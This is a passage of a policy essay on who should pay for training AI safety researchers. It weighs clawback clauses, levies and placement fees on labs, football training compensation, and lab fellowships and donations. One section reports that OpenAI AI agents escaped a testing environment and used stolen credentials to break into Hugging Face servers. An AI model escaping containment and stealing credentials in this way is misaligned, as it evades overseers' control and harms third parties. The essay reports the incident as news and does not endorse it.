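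Tax relief makes this cheaper for the fellow without reducing what the charity gets. Under US federal rules for 2026, people can deduct cash gifts to most charities up to 60% of their income, so half of gross pay fits within the limit. A single person who earned $350,000 and donated half would save roughly $50,000 in federal income tax, which brings the cost down to about $125,000 a year. A PhD fellow's total cost would then pass the $200,000 stipend in the 20th month instead of the 14th. In the UK, payroll giving has a similar effect because the donation comes out of pay before income tax.

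Even with the relief, a fellow would keep less from a lab job than from a job at the nonprofit. After federal income and payroll taxes, the fellow at the lab would keep about $122,000, while someone earning $200,000 at the nonprofit and donating nothing would keep about $149,000. Without the clause, the fellow at the lab would keep about $247,000. State taxes would change these figures, but probably not their order.

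This assumes the tax authorities accept the payments as gifts. They probably would if the charity had given the fellow nothing in return. If the agreed charity were the Future of Life Institute itself, the payments might look more like repayment for the fellowship.

The clause is harder to apply to stock than to salary. Employees of a privately held lab may be unable to sell shares until the company arranges a sale, and they often can't transfer options at all. The clause covers half of the options as well as half of the monthly pay, but it sets no date for handing over the options or valuing them. If the company's value rose tenfold between the grant and the sale, the choice of date would affect the amount owed more than the salary would.

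### Recovering a cost or sharing in earnings

Most of the medical schemes base the debt on what the funder spent, and people who repay it owe nothing more. Under the Buterin clause, the amount owed doesn't depend on what the fellowship cost. A fellow with one year of support owes the same share of their pay as a fellow with five, and the institute doesn't necessarily get any of its money back.

The two approaches also have different effects on the decision to join a lab. A fixed debt matters less as salaries rise. Someone who owes $200,000 and gets an offer of $700,000 can clear the debt in a few months. A share of earnings rises with the offer. If the lab pays W, the alternative job pays V and the fellow must give up a fraction s, the alternative pays better when

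(1 − s)W < V

With s at one half, a fellow ends up with more money at a lab only if the lab pays more than twice what the alternative does. A nonprofit offering $200,000 could therefore compete on money with any lab offer below $400,000. To leave the fellow with $350,000 a year before tax, the lab would have to pay $700,000 a year. Labs sometimes pay that much, so the clause makes nonprofits more competitive but doesn't guarantee that fellows will choose them.

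A fixed debt is easier to justify, because the fellow is repaying the sum they received. A fellow who has already donated several times the value of the fellowship could fairly ask why they should keep giving.

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati faced a similar question in the 1970s, when many doctors, engineers and scientists were leaving poor countries for rich ones. He proposed an extra income tax on these emigrants. The rich countries would collect the tax and pass the money on for development. In the best-known version, the rate was 10% for the first ten years after they moved.

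Bhagwati thought that people who stayed behind could lose when skilled workers left, for example by having fewer doctors, and that they deserved compensation. Emigrants also gained a great deal, partly because rich countries admitted so few people that those who got in earned far more than they could at home. It seemed fair to share some of that gain. Neither reason depended on the cost of the emigrant's education. The tax would have needed rich countries' cooperation, and none adopted it. Critics objected to taxing migrants more than their neighbours on the same income.

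Some of this applies to AI safety. Nonprofits lose when a good researcher leaves for a lab, and the researcher gains a salary that few other employers could offer. A charity that helped make the move possible could reasonably ask for some of that gain, even if the training was cheap. Fellows also have less reason to complain than Bhagwati's emigrants would have had, because they agree to the terms before taking the money.

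But Bhagwati's rate was low enough that most emigrants would still have been much better off abroad. With a 10% tax, a lab offering $350,000 would remain far more attractive than a nonprofit offering $200,000. The tax would come to $350,000 over ten years, and a Buterin fellow on the same salary would donate that much in two years. Bhagwati wanted to raise money from people who moved, whereas the institute's rate is high enough to stop many fellows from joining labs, which makes sense if it believes the work there does harm.

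If harm is the reason, though, pay is a poor measure of it. A well-paid alignment researcher would owe more than a junior engineer working on pretraining, and it is hard to believe the researcher does more harm. A funder that mainly wanted a fair return could use a lower rate for a fixed period, as Bhagwati did. A funder that only wanted its money back could ask for half of the fellow's pay until the donations matched the award. A PhD fellow earning $350,000 would repay the stipend alone in 14 months, and the money could go straight to the next student.

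## Charging the labs for the researchers they hire

A charity could also charge the lab that hires a fellow instead of charging the fellow. The lab gains the most from the hire and can best afford to pay. The fellow would owe nothing and could work anywhere. A charge on labs should therefore put off fewer applicants than a service obligation or a clawback, since people who aren't sure where they want to work wouldn't have to promise anything.

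Critics who say that charities subsidise the labs don't appear to have published a scheme for charging the labs, so the closest models come from football and US immigration law.

There is also an economic argument for a charge. A lab that trains a safety researcher can lose that person to a rival a month later, and the rival benefits without having paid for the training. Each lab therefore has a reason to spend less on training than would be best for the labs as a group. In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, the ARM Fund, a charitable fund for reducing risks from AI, says that nonprofits and universities can train more specialists than industry would pay for on its own. The fund gives this as a reason for charities to pay, but it is just as good a reason to make every lab contribute, because then none of them can leave the cost to the others.

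Labs could reply that they already contribute through their employees, who mentor many MATS fellows. Kidd guessed on The Cognitive Revolution that mid-level and senior people on the labs' safety teams earn over $1 million a year, or about $500 an hour. At that rate, two hours of mentoring a week for twelve weeks would be worth $12,000 per fellow, more than a quarter of what the basic programme costs. Kidd also said that many organisations donate credits for using AI models. But mentors benefit too, since MATS said in an appeal for donations on the funding site Manifund that its fellows are often "good research assistants and future hires" for them.

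Some funders would not want the money. A charity that counts a safety job at a lab as a success may not want to make its alumni more expensive to hire. The Future of Life Institute, which thinks such jobs do net harm, would be unlikely to think a payment from OpenAI made up for that harm. A charge on labs mainly suits funders who don't mind where fellows work but object to paying to train the labs' employees.

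### Three ways to charge

Voluntary co-funding is the simplest arrangement. A training programme or a shared fund sets a budget, each lab decides how much to give, and the programme trains fellows as before. Nobody has to track where the fellows work afterwards. However, a lab that gives nothing can hire just as many fellows as a lab that gives millions, and any lab can stop giving when money is short.

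The programme and the lab sign a placement fee agreement before the fellowship starts. If the lab hires a fellow within a set period, it reports the hire and pays an invoice. Recruiters and some training programmes charge this way. The Recurse Center, a free retreat for programmers in New York, has long supported itself by charging companies that hire its alumni.

A lab that hasn't signed an agreement would owe nothing, and MATS can't stop it from contacting a fellow whose paper is online. MATS could put pressure on labs to sign by accepting mentors only from those that had. But many people apply to MATS to work with those mentors, so MATS might back down if a lab threatened to withdraw them.

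Placement fees also reward the programme for an outcome its critics dislike. If MATS earned $70,000 when a fellow joined OpenAI and nothing when the same fellow joined METR, it would have a reason to steer fellows towards OpenAI. It might also start admitting the applicants labs would find most useful. Paying the fees into a separate fund for all training programmes would weaken this incentive.

A compulsory levy needs a law in which the legislature sets which companies must pay and how much. A tax authority collects the money, and a public body passes it on to training programmes. A lab pays even if it never hires a fellow, on the theory that it benefits from a larger supply of researchers. Many countries already have training levies, with mixed results. A levy on AI labs would take years to set up, and the public body might prefer to train data analysts rather than alignment researchers.

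### A recruiter's fee and the cost of a fellow

Recruiters who are paid only when a candidate takes the job usually charge 20% to 25% of first-year salary. Executive search firms often charge about a third.

| First-year salary | 20% fee | 25% fee | 33% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $50,000 | $62,500 | $82,500 |
| $350,000 | $70,000 | $87,500 | $115,500 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 | $165,000 |

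If a junior engineer is paid $350,000, as Kidd guesses, an ordinary recruiter's fee is well above the $40,000 to $45,000 cost of a twelve-week fellowship. The fee roughly matches the $75,000 to $80,000 average cost with extensions included, but is less than the $135,000 cost for a fellow who stays a full year. Kidd's guess may include stock, which recruiters usually leave out when calculating fees, so the fee in the $250,000 row could be closer to what a lab would pay.

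A fee that covers the cost of one fellow won't pay for a whole cohort, because labs won't hire every fellow. If labs hired a quarter of the fellows and paid $87,500 for each, MATS would receive about $22,000 per fellow admitted, less than a third of the average cost.

The parties could also disagree about what a fellow costs. In a 2024 appeal to donors on Manifund, MATS said each additional fellow would cost $24,400, while in the main text it gave a cost of about $35,000 per fellow, excluding staff time. A lab would probably argue for the lower, marginal figure, but MATS couldn't run for long if everyone paid only that.

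### What the labs already pay for

Anthropic runs the largest lab fellowship in AI safety. It began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, who were not Anthropic employees, and now lasts four months. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows choose among projects that Anthropic researchers pitch, and aim to produce a public output such as a paper. Applicants don't need a PhD or machine learning experience.

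Anthropic's fellowship pays a stipend of $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and Anthropic adds about $15,000 a month for compute. Together, these come to roughly $125,000 per fellow over four months, about three times the cost of MATS's basic programme.

Over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. The company earlier reported a figure of over 40% for the first cohort alone. Fellows aren't guaranteed a job, and Anthropic said in a posting for the July 2026 cohorts that 25% to 50% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort. On the current terms, if 35% join, Anthropic spends about $360,000 on fellowships for each fellow it hires.

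That sum pays for research as well as recruitment. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and one developed a way to block new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) using only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes this method as a key component of the protections on its models. Even so, a company that pays $125,000 to train a fellow it has about a one in three chance of hiring could hardly call $87,500 for a successful MATS hire excessive.

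OpenAI announced a similar programme in April 2026. Its first fellows started in September and will finish in February 2027, so there are no hiring figures yet. OpenAI offers them mentors and credits for its models but no access to its internal systems, and expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset (OpenAI, 2026). The stipend and compute allowance are the same as Anthropic's, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. A fellow who completes the programme would cost about $150,000.

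The ARM Fund also wrote that major labs pay for established researchers and don't concentrate on training newcomers. That was fair in 2023, but these two programmes have made it out of date. They could weaken the case for a charge, because a lab can now say it trains its own people. But a lab that runs its own fellowship chooses the fellows, mentors and research questions, and sees the best candidates first. Anthropic's recruitment page describes Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that handles applications and hosts fellows, as its "official recruiting partner" for the programme.

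Most Anthropic fellows don't join Anthropic, and the company says it has helped many of them do safety work elsewhere. Other employers get those researchers without paying for their training, just as Anthropic does when it hires from MATS. A fair levy might therefore give labs some credit for their own fellowships, perhaps only for fellows who take jobs at other organisations.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also paid into one shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, which they set up in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as more than $10 million but does not separate the labs' share from the donors'. The Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded, has managed the fund directly since the outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced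 its closure in 2025.

The AI Safety Fund pays for research rather than training. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, in December 2025 it gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. They include Apollo Research and FAR.AI, both nonprofits that hire from the same job market as the labs. The grants may therefore help pay for jobs that fellows take outside the labs, but they don't reimburse whoever trained those fellows. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrowly defined research projects. At MATS's average cost per fellow, the fund's whole $10 million would have trained about 130 fellows.

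Anthropic has recently committed much more money to people who will work for someone else. Cabili (2026) reported in *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits* that Claude Corps will place 1,000 early-career workers at more than 400 US nonprofits. Each will receive an $85,000 salary for a year, according to Anthropic's *Claude Corps* page. Their work isn't safety research, and teaching nonprofits to use Claude is good for Anthropic's business. But the same money would put about 1,900 people through MATS, including extensions, so cost can't be the main reason that labs don't fund a shared programme on that scale.

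### Training compensation in football

For decades, football clubs have had to pay other clubs for training the players they sign. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, requires a club that signs a young player from abroad to pay the clubs that trained the player. Under the 2016 rules described by Football Legal, the payment is due when the player signs a first professional contract, and again at each transfer until the end of the season in which they turn 23.

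The price depends on the category of the club and the length of the training. National associations sort their clubs into up to four categories, each with a fixed annual amount. For Europe in 2025 the amounts were €90,000, €60,000, €30,000 and €10,000, according to Sportaran's *Training compensation for Armenian clubs in 2025*. FIFA counts years of training between the ages of 12 and 21, according to the Football Association of Ireland's guide, *FIFA Solidarity and Compensation Payments*. When a player moves to a higher-category club within the EU, FIFA uses the average of the two clubs' amounts. If a player trained from 16 to 19 at a €30,000 club and then joined a €90,000 club in another EU country, the new club would owe three times €60,000, or €180,000.

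Outside Europe, FIFA generally uses the training cost for the new club, since that is what the club would have spent to train the player itself. Under the same rule, an AI lab's fee would depend on what it saved by not training the researcher. Judging by Anthropic's fellowship, that might be around $125,000.

European law limits how much a football club can claim when a player it trained signs elsewhere. Olivier Bernard trained for three seasons at the French club Olympique Lyonnais, under rules that obliged trainees to sign their first professional contract with the club that trained them. According to EUbusiness, he turned down a one-year contract with Lyon and joined Newcastle United in England, and Lyon claimed €53,357.16 from him. Courthouse News reported that this was what he would have earned in the first year.

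In *Olympique Lyonnais v Olivier Bernard and Newcastle* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that clubs may seek compensation for training young players, because the prospect of receiving it encourages them to provide that training. But it ruled that the French scheme went too far because the damages were unrelated to the actual cost of training. The court's press release, *Fußballvereine dürfen für von ihnen ausgebildete Nachwuchsspieler eine Ausbildungsentschädigung fordern* (2010), adds that the amount should take account of trainees who never turn professional as well as those who do.

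The ruling concerned the free movement of workers in the EU, and it wouldn't govern a contract between an American charity and an American lab. It is still a useful test of what is fair. A recruiter's percentage would fail it, because two fellows with identical training would generate different fees if one negotiated a better salary. A fee that reflected the cost of training would pass, and could include a share of the cost of fellows who didn't work out:

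F = c / p

F is the fee, c is the cost per fellow and p is the proportion of fellows whom the programme counts as successes. If the three quarters of MATS alumni who do safety work all count, the fee for the twelve-week programme is about $57,000, or $103,000 using the average cost with extensions. If only those who join labs count, and they are a quarter of the total, the fees rise to $170,000 and $310,000. These higher fees would be unfair to the labs, because they would be paying to train researchers for METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. A safety charity gets what it wanted when a fellow joins METR, unlike a football club whose trainee never plays professionally.

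FIFA had trouble collecting the money for years. Clubs often didn't know that a player they had trained had moved, or couldn't afford to pursue a claim, Daily Sabah reported. In November 2022 FIFA opened a clearing house in Paris to collect the payments and pass them on. The process starts with an electronic record of where the player trained, which clubs and national associations check, according to FIFA's *Regulations and explanatory notes*. The clearing house then tells the buying club how much it owes, and the club has 30 days to pay.

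FIFA (2025) reported that, two and a half years after the clearing house began operating, the sums allocated and paid out were more than triple the amounts distributed before it existed. By July 2026 the total had reached almost $1 billion, of which more than $639 million had been distributed (FIFA, 2026). These totals also include a separate payment of up to 5% of later transfer fees. Part of the remainder has not been paid because some clubs haven't met the clearing house's requirements. The increase is probably due more to better collection than to greater willingness to pay, since clubs were already required to pay.

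FIFA can make clubs pay because it controls who plays. A professional player needs an international certificate to transfer between countries, so each of these transfers leaves a record, and a club that refuses to pay risks punishment. No organisation has this power over AI labs. Even FIFA has had to share its authority. FIFA's *Bureau of the Council approves new regulatory framework* (2026) announced that future changes to the employment parts of its transfer rules will need the agreement of the players' union, the clubs and the leagues. AI safety fellows have no union to negotiate such rules for them.

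Workers' interests could matter, because billing the employer can still limit the worker's options. A football club choosing between two similar teenagers may prefer the one who comes without a €180,000 bill. A $57,000 fee wouldn't deter a lab that badly wanted a researcher, but it might count against a borderline candidate or come out of the signing bonus.

### The H-1B training fee

The United States charges employers for training regardless of who trained the person they hire. H-1B visas let companies employ foreign professionals, many of them software engineers. Technology companies complained of a shortage, so in 1998 Congress agreed to admit more of these workers and, in return, made employers pay towards training Americans.

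An employer petitioning for an H-1B worker pays a fee of $1,500, or $750 if it has no more than 25 full-time employees in the United States. It usually pays again the first time it extends the worker's stay, and a new employer pays when the worker changes jobs. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt. Half of the money goes to the Department of Labor for job training. The National Science Foundation gets 30% for scholarships for low-income students and 10% for science education in schools. The remaining 10% covers the cost of processing applications.

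Employers can't make the H-1B worker repay the training fee. They also have no say in who receives the training, and a trainee may go to work for a competitor or leave the industry. The government collects the fee easily because it won't consider the petition until the employer has paid. The $100,000 payment that President Trump attached to many new H-1B petitions in September 2025 was a separate charge and didn't fund training.

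A similar charge on AI labs could apply to every technical hire, wherever the person trained. Labs would pay the same fee for MATS fellows as for anyone else, so it wouldn't discourage them from hiring fellows. The fee could also be small. Three cohorts of 120 MATS fellows a year, with extensions, cost about $28 million. If the labs together made 5,000 technical hires a year, a fee of $5,600 per hire, or 1.6% of a $350,000 salary, would cover that. At the H-1B rate of $1,500, they would need to make almost 19,000 hires a year to cover it.

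The weak point of a charge per hire is what would trigger it, because employers need the government's permission to hire an H-1B worker but not to hire a US citizen. A charge on all technical hires would require a new reporting duty and a definition of "technical" that labs couldn't easily avoid. A levy on the whole payroll would be easier, because companies already report it to the tax authorities.

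### What a charge on AI labs would need

Each of these schemes has to specify who pays, what triggers the payment, how much it is and who collects it. The table gives one workable version of each scheme. The levy rate assumes that the labs have a combined payroll of $12 billion and that the levy covers the $28 million a year for MATS.

| Form | Payer | Trigger | Price | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
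| Co-funding | Labs that volunteer | A pledge for several years | An agreed share of the training budget | A fund that no lab controls |
| Placement fee | Labs that sign a contract | A hire within two years of the fellowship | About $57,000, more after an extension | A clearing house for all programmes |
| Levy | Every lab above a legal threshold | Annual payroll | About 0.23% of payroll | The tax authority |

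Defining which labs would pay a levy is easier than it was a few years ago, because the levy could borrow a definition from California's SB 53. That law places its heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. This definition would miss a small new lab with rich investors and little revenue, which might be hiring fellows just as eagerly.

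A placement fee needs a time limit, but any limit gives labs a reason to delay hiring until it passes. Whoever sets the fee must also decide whether it applies when a fellow spends six months at a nonprofit before moving to a lab, or when a lab gains researchers by buying their start-up. If a fellow has trained at several programmes, the fee could be divided by time, as in football. With ten weeks at one programme and thirty at another, the second would receive three quarters of the fee.

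The programmes would also have to find out which of their alumni the labs hire. MATS's 2024 survey reached under half of the alumni it was meant to cover, which is too few to rely on for invoicing. LinkedIn would show most moves, and the contract could require labs to check new employees against a list of alumni. A single clearing house could track hires for every programme. Constellation already hosts fellows for both Anthropic and OpenAI and could probably handle the administration, but an organisation that works for the labs is an awkward choice to collect money from them.

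Competition law could complicate any joint arrangement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working together on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on what the law permits. Separate donations to a common fund carry little risk. An agreement between labs on a fee per hire would be riskier, because they compete for the same researchers and a regulator might see it as an attempt to hold down recruiting costs. Training programmes that agreed on a common price could face a similar accusation as sellers. A programme could avoid most of this risk by setting its own fee and signing a separate contract with each lab. A levy would also largely avoid the problem, because the legislature would set the price.

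## The case for attaching no conditions

Many people who run or fund fellowships think a fellow's move to a lab is what the donor paid for, so they see no need to correct it or seek compensation. Labs have the most capable models and the computing power to experiment on them, and they decide how to train a model and when to release it. A university group can invent a better test for dangerous behaviour in a model, but the test makes little difference until a lab adopts it. If the charity wants safer models, a penalty for joining a lab's safety team would punish fellows for doing what the charity hoped they would do.

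MATS staff defended this view in 2024, when critics asked online why so many fellows wanted to work at labs. The staff thought it was generally good for researchers to join lab safety teams. They wanted those teams to be larger, more experienced in research and more committed to reducing the risks. They expected MATS to help, partly because senior lab researchers could hire people whose work they had watched for up to six and a half months. If an alumnus ended up in capabilities work, the staff would still prefer someone who cared about the risks, although they would have to weigh that against having improved the person's research skills.

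The staff accepted that well-meaning researchers at a lab might come to care less about safety or find it hard to raise the alarm, and they planned a workshop on lab safety culture.

One critic replied that training people for lab safety teams could do some good, but that MATS could do more by training them for policy work. MATS answered that it couldn't find enough policy mentors. It had approached seven for summer 2023, and only one was interested. The staff also conceded that a fellow choosing between two useful jobs might take the better-paid one without considering how many others were doing so, and that MATS might be adding to the problem. But they thought this would matter only if labs kept hiring and other organisations made poor offers. They considered both unlikely, because each extra researcher adds less to a big team, and METR and Apollo Research paid fairly well. They now look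 wrong about lab hiring, since Kidd says Anthropic's alignment science group is tripling every year.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, worked at Open Philanthropy for nearly seven years. He left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and published a long explanation of the decision.

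Carlsmith argues that labs are unusually well placed to set an example in how to test for danger, publish credible evidence of it and support sensible regulation. All three could help slow AI development as well as make it safer, so even someone whose priority is slowing it might do more from inside. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm but doesn't base the decision on that, because a safety researcher can do good at a company that does harm overall. The Future of Life Institute's donation clause, by contrast, depends on which company someone works for, regardless of their job there.

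Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He concedes that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions won't help much. Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and he accepts that he is adding to the concentration. Anthropic shares would give him a financial reason to oppose costly safety measures, but he plans to accept the shares for now and keep the decision under review.

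He negotiated some protection for his independence. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If that freedom turns out to be worth less than he hoped, he will see that as a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith's career also gives some support to service obligations. He feels lucky to have worked out and published his main views before joining a lab, where colleagues might have shaped them. A year or two at a nonprofit could give a new researcher the same chance. But nobody required him to spend those years outside a lab, and a junior fellow might learn more from a good team at a lab than from a weak one elsewhere.

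### Keeping the mentors

Conditions could also drive away some of the lab employees MATS relies on as mentors. Judging from mentors' ratings of fellows, between a third and two fifths of the winter 2023–24 cohort had a mentor at a lab. If MATS made fellows work outside the labs for two years, these mentors would lose a source of recruits, and some might spend their time on their own company's fellowship instead.

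The Future of Life Institute's clause is less risky because its fellows work with university supervisors. No programme that relies on lab mentors appears to have tried a similar one, so nobody knows how many mentors would leave. Some would probably stay, since they get help with their research during the programme whether or not they can hire the fellow afterwards. But MATS would find it hard to replace even a quarter of its lab mentors quickly.

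### Money that comes back without a contract

People who join labs can also give some of their earnings to charity without a contract requiring it. Carlsmith guesses that many donors in his circle should be glad that Anthropic employees accepted shares, despite the conflict of interest, depending on how much the employees give and to whom.

Anthropic's initial public offering has made the potential sums very large. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. The offering and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026).

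The table values the promised shares at the offering price. The two employee figures scale down estimates by TechCrunch, which assumed $95 a share.

| Source | Value at $83 | Where the shares are | Grants to charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their stakes | $112 billion | With the founders | Timing and recipients undecided |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | In a company that Anthropic wholly owns | No timetable |
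| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Most can't move until spring 2027 | No published total |
| Anthropic's match for employees | About $46 billion | Depends on employees' gifts | No published total |

The founders' pledges are the largest sum and the least secure. Anthropic describes them in its filing for the offering as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell shares. Sataua (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders could each donate 98% of their shares without giving up control, because they would still help to direct a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

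The Public Benefit Fund already holds shares equal to 5% of the company, but Anthropic owns the fund. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half.

Employees have made firmer commitments. About half of the staff take part in the donation programme, and Anthropic matches share donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. One employee says the match covers up to half of an early employee's shares and a quarter of a later one's, and describes their own pledge of half as legally binding. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic reported a non-cash expense for charitable giving before the offering, so some stock may already have been transferred.

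Even a completed gift may not reach a working charity for years. Many donors use donor-advised funds, which hold charitable money until the donor recommends a grant and have no annual payout requirement. Employees have also had earlier chances to sell shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported a sale of up to $6 billion of staff shares in February 2026. An employee writing before that sale believed many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier sales to buy more shares through their stock options so they could give more later.

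The grants Anthropic itself has announced are far smaller, and none of them pays for training safety researchers. In November it promised $50 million to a fund for charities in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. It has also committed $200 million to research on AI and jobs, and has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

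Employees' own gifts are more promising. One per cent of their pledges, about $200 million, would pay for three MATS cohorts a year, including extensions, for roughly seven years. Placement fees would be unlikely to raise as much. But donors would have to choose training over global health, animal welfare and the other causes they could fund, and someone would have to assess the applications. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had only three people investigating grants for technical safety research, and they handled more than $140 million that year.

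The record of earlier technology donors gives some reason for caution. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier ones.

However, the giving is a weaker argument against conditions than its size suggests. Most of the money belongs to founders and the company, and they could give just as much if MATS charged labs for each fellow they hired. Only gifts from former fellows clearly depend on fellows joining labs, and nobody has published a figure for those. The sums also come from one company, so they are a poor guide to what fellows at Google DeepMind or Meta will give. A charity that takes lab-linked money may also find it harder to criticise the labs.

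### Whether safety staff change what labs do

The main argument for placing researchers at labs depends on what they can achieve there. They can improve a lab's technical work, as the Anthropic fellow's method of blocking jailbreaks did. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing misuse of its products, so this is good evidence of influence only where safety and commercial interests coincide.

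Decisions to delay a model or give up revenue are a harder test, and staff have little formal power over them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders get a class of shares that can vote on only a few matters. The founders control just over half of the general vote, and an independent trust can elect most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. A safety researcher who opposed a release would therefore have to persuade the leadership. That may be easier at Anthropic than at most companies, but a donor cannot check.

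Safety researchers at a lab risk being fired as well as losing the argument, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. On 9 October it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

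OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said its own investigation had found that the three researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the dismissals and OpenAI's statements about them had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

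OpenAI hasn't said what information it accuses the three of mishandling, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the researchers are right, OpenAI fired them for doing the work that donors hope safety staff will do. If OpenAI is right, the case is much less troubling, but staff who deal with outside investigators still have to follow the company's rules on what they can share. Before they were fired, the three held positions that nobody at a nonprofit could have held. The dismissals are a reason to keep some good researchers outside the labs, but they don't show that researchers inside achieve nothing.

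### Whether they stay, and whether labs would train them anyway

A placement on a safety team also loses value if the researcher later moves to capabilities work. MATS's best evidence on this risk is indirect. In winter 2023–24, mentors scored each fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk out of ten. The median was eight, and 85% of fellows scored at least six. A five meant the fellow might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient.

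Critics pointed out that many of the mentors worked at labs. But those mentors gave a score of six or more to only 78% of their fellows, compared with 90% for other mentors. MATS suggested that lab mentors might be stricter judges, or that their fellows might be less committed. One critic thought the second explanation much more likely. If so, the fellows with the best route into a lab are also the most likely to drift away from safety work.

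A score given during a fellowship is a weak guide to what someone will do after five years of high pay and pressure from colleagues. MATS knew of one alumnus who joined a lab's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as possible, so people do move toward safety work. Nobody appears to have followed a group of lab safety hires for long enough to show whether moves toward safety work or away from it are more common.

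It is also unclear how much charities add. If a lab has ten safety posts and plenty of good candidates, a fellowship only changes who fills them, and the donor gains only to the extent that the fellow is better than the next candidate. If the lab would otherwise leave a post empty, the donor gains much more. MATS thinks its fellows lead to more hires overall. Anthropic's willingness to spend about $360,000 on its own fellowships for each fellow it hires supports that view, because a company with plenty of good candidates would have little reason to spend that much.

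But the same spending suggests Anthropic would train more people itself if charities stopped. It can afford to, since it had $131 billion on hand even before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count. The case for charitable training was stronger before 2025, because the large lab fellowships didn't exist yet. Today the case rests more on what labs wouldn't provide, such as training for people who haven't decided where to work, or research no lab wants to supervise.

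### Where the four positions part

The table sets out the main disagreements. The clawback column draws on the Future of Life Institute's view of the labs, which other supporters of a clawback might not share.

| Point in dispute | No conditions | Service obligation | Clawback | Charging the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is safety work at a lab a good result? | Yes | Often, but other employers need the researcher more | No, in the institute's view | Often, but the lab should pay for it |
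| Who should choose the fellow's job? | The fellow | The funder, for a fixed time | The fellow, at a price | The fellow |
| Will conditions change careers for the better? | Probably not | Yes, by keeping people outside for a time | Yes, by making lab jobs less attractive | They don't need to |
| What will good applicants do? | Avoid programmes with conditions | Accept a fair exchange | Accept if they share the funder's aims | Apply as before |
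| Are there enough good jobs elsewhere? | Doubtful | Yes, or funders can create them | Yes, though they needn't be in safety | It matters less |
| Can charities rely on voluntary giving? | Largely | It doesn't supply researchers | No, so the fellow must give | No, so the lab must pay |

The sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Someone who favours no conditions would not restrict fellows until there is good evidence that restrictions help. A critic would answer that a charity shouldn't train staff for a trillion-dollar company until it can show that the company wouldn't have trained them itself.

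## Whether obligations change where people work

Most of the evidence on service obligations comes from medicine, where governments have used them for decades. Bärnighausen and Bloom pooled results from 25 programmes and found that 71% of participants had completed their service or were still serving. The uncertainty range for that estimate was 60% to 80%, and rates in individual programmes ranged from 33% to 100%.

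The 71% probably overstates how well the programmes did. It covers only people who had finished their training and were free to serve, so it leaves out students who took the money but dropped out of medical school. It also counts people partway through their service as successes, although some of them may have left early.

In the four programmes where participants couldn't pay to be released, 84% served, compared with 67% in the programmes that offered this buyout. Results varied so much within each group that the difference was not statistically significant. Bärnighausen and Bloom suggest that people who have decided not to serve will get out of it whatever the contract allows. They may be right, but four programmes are too few to show that a buyout makes no difference.

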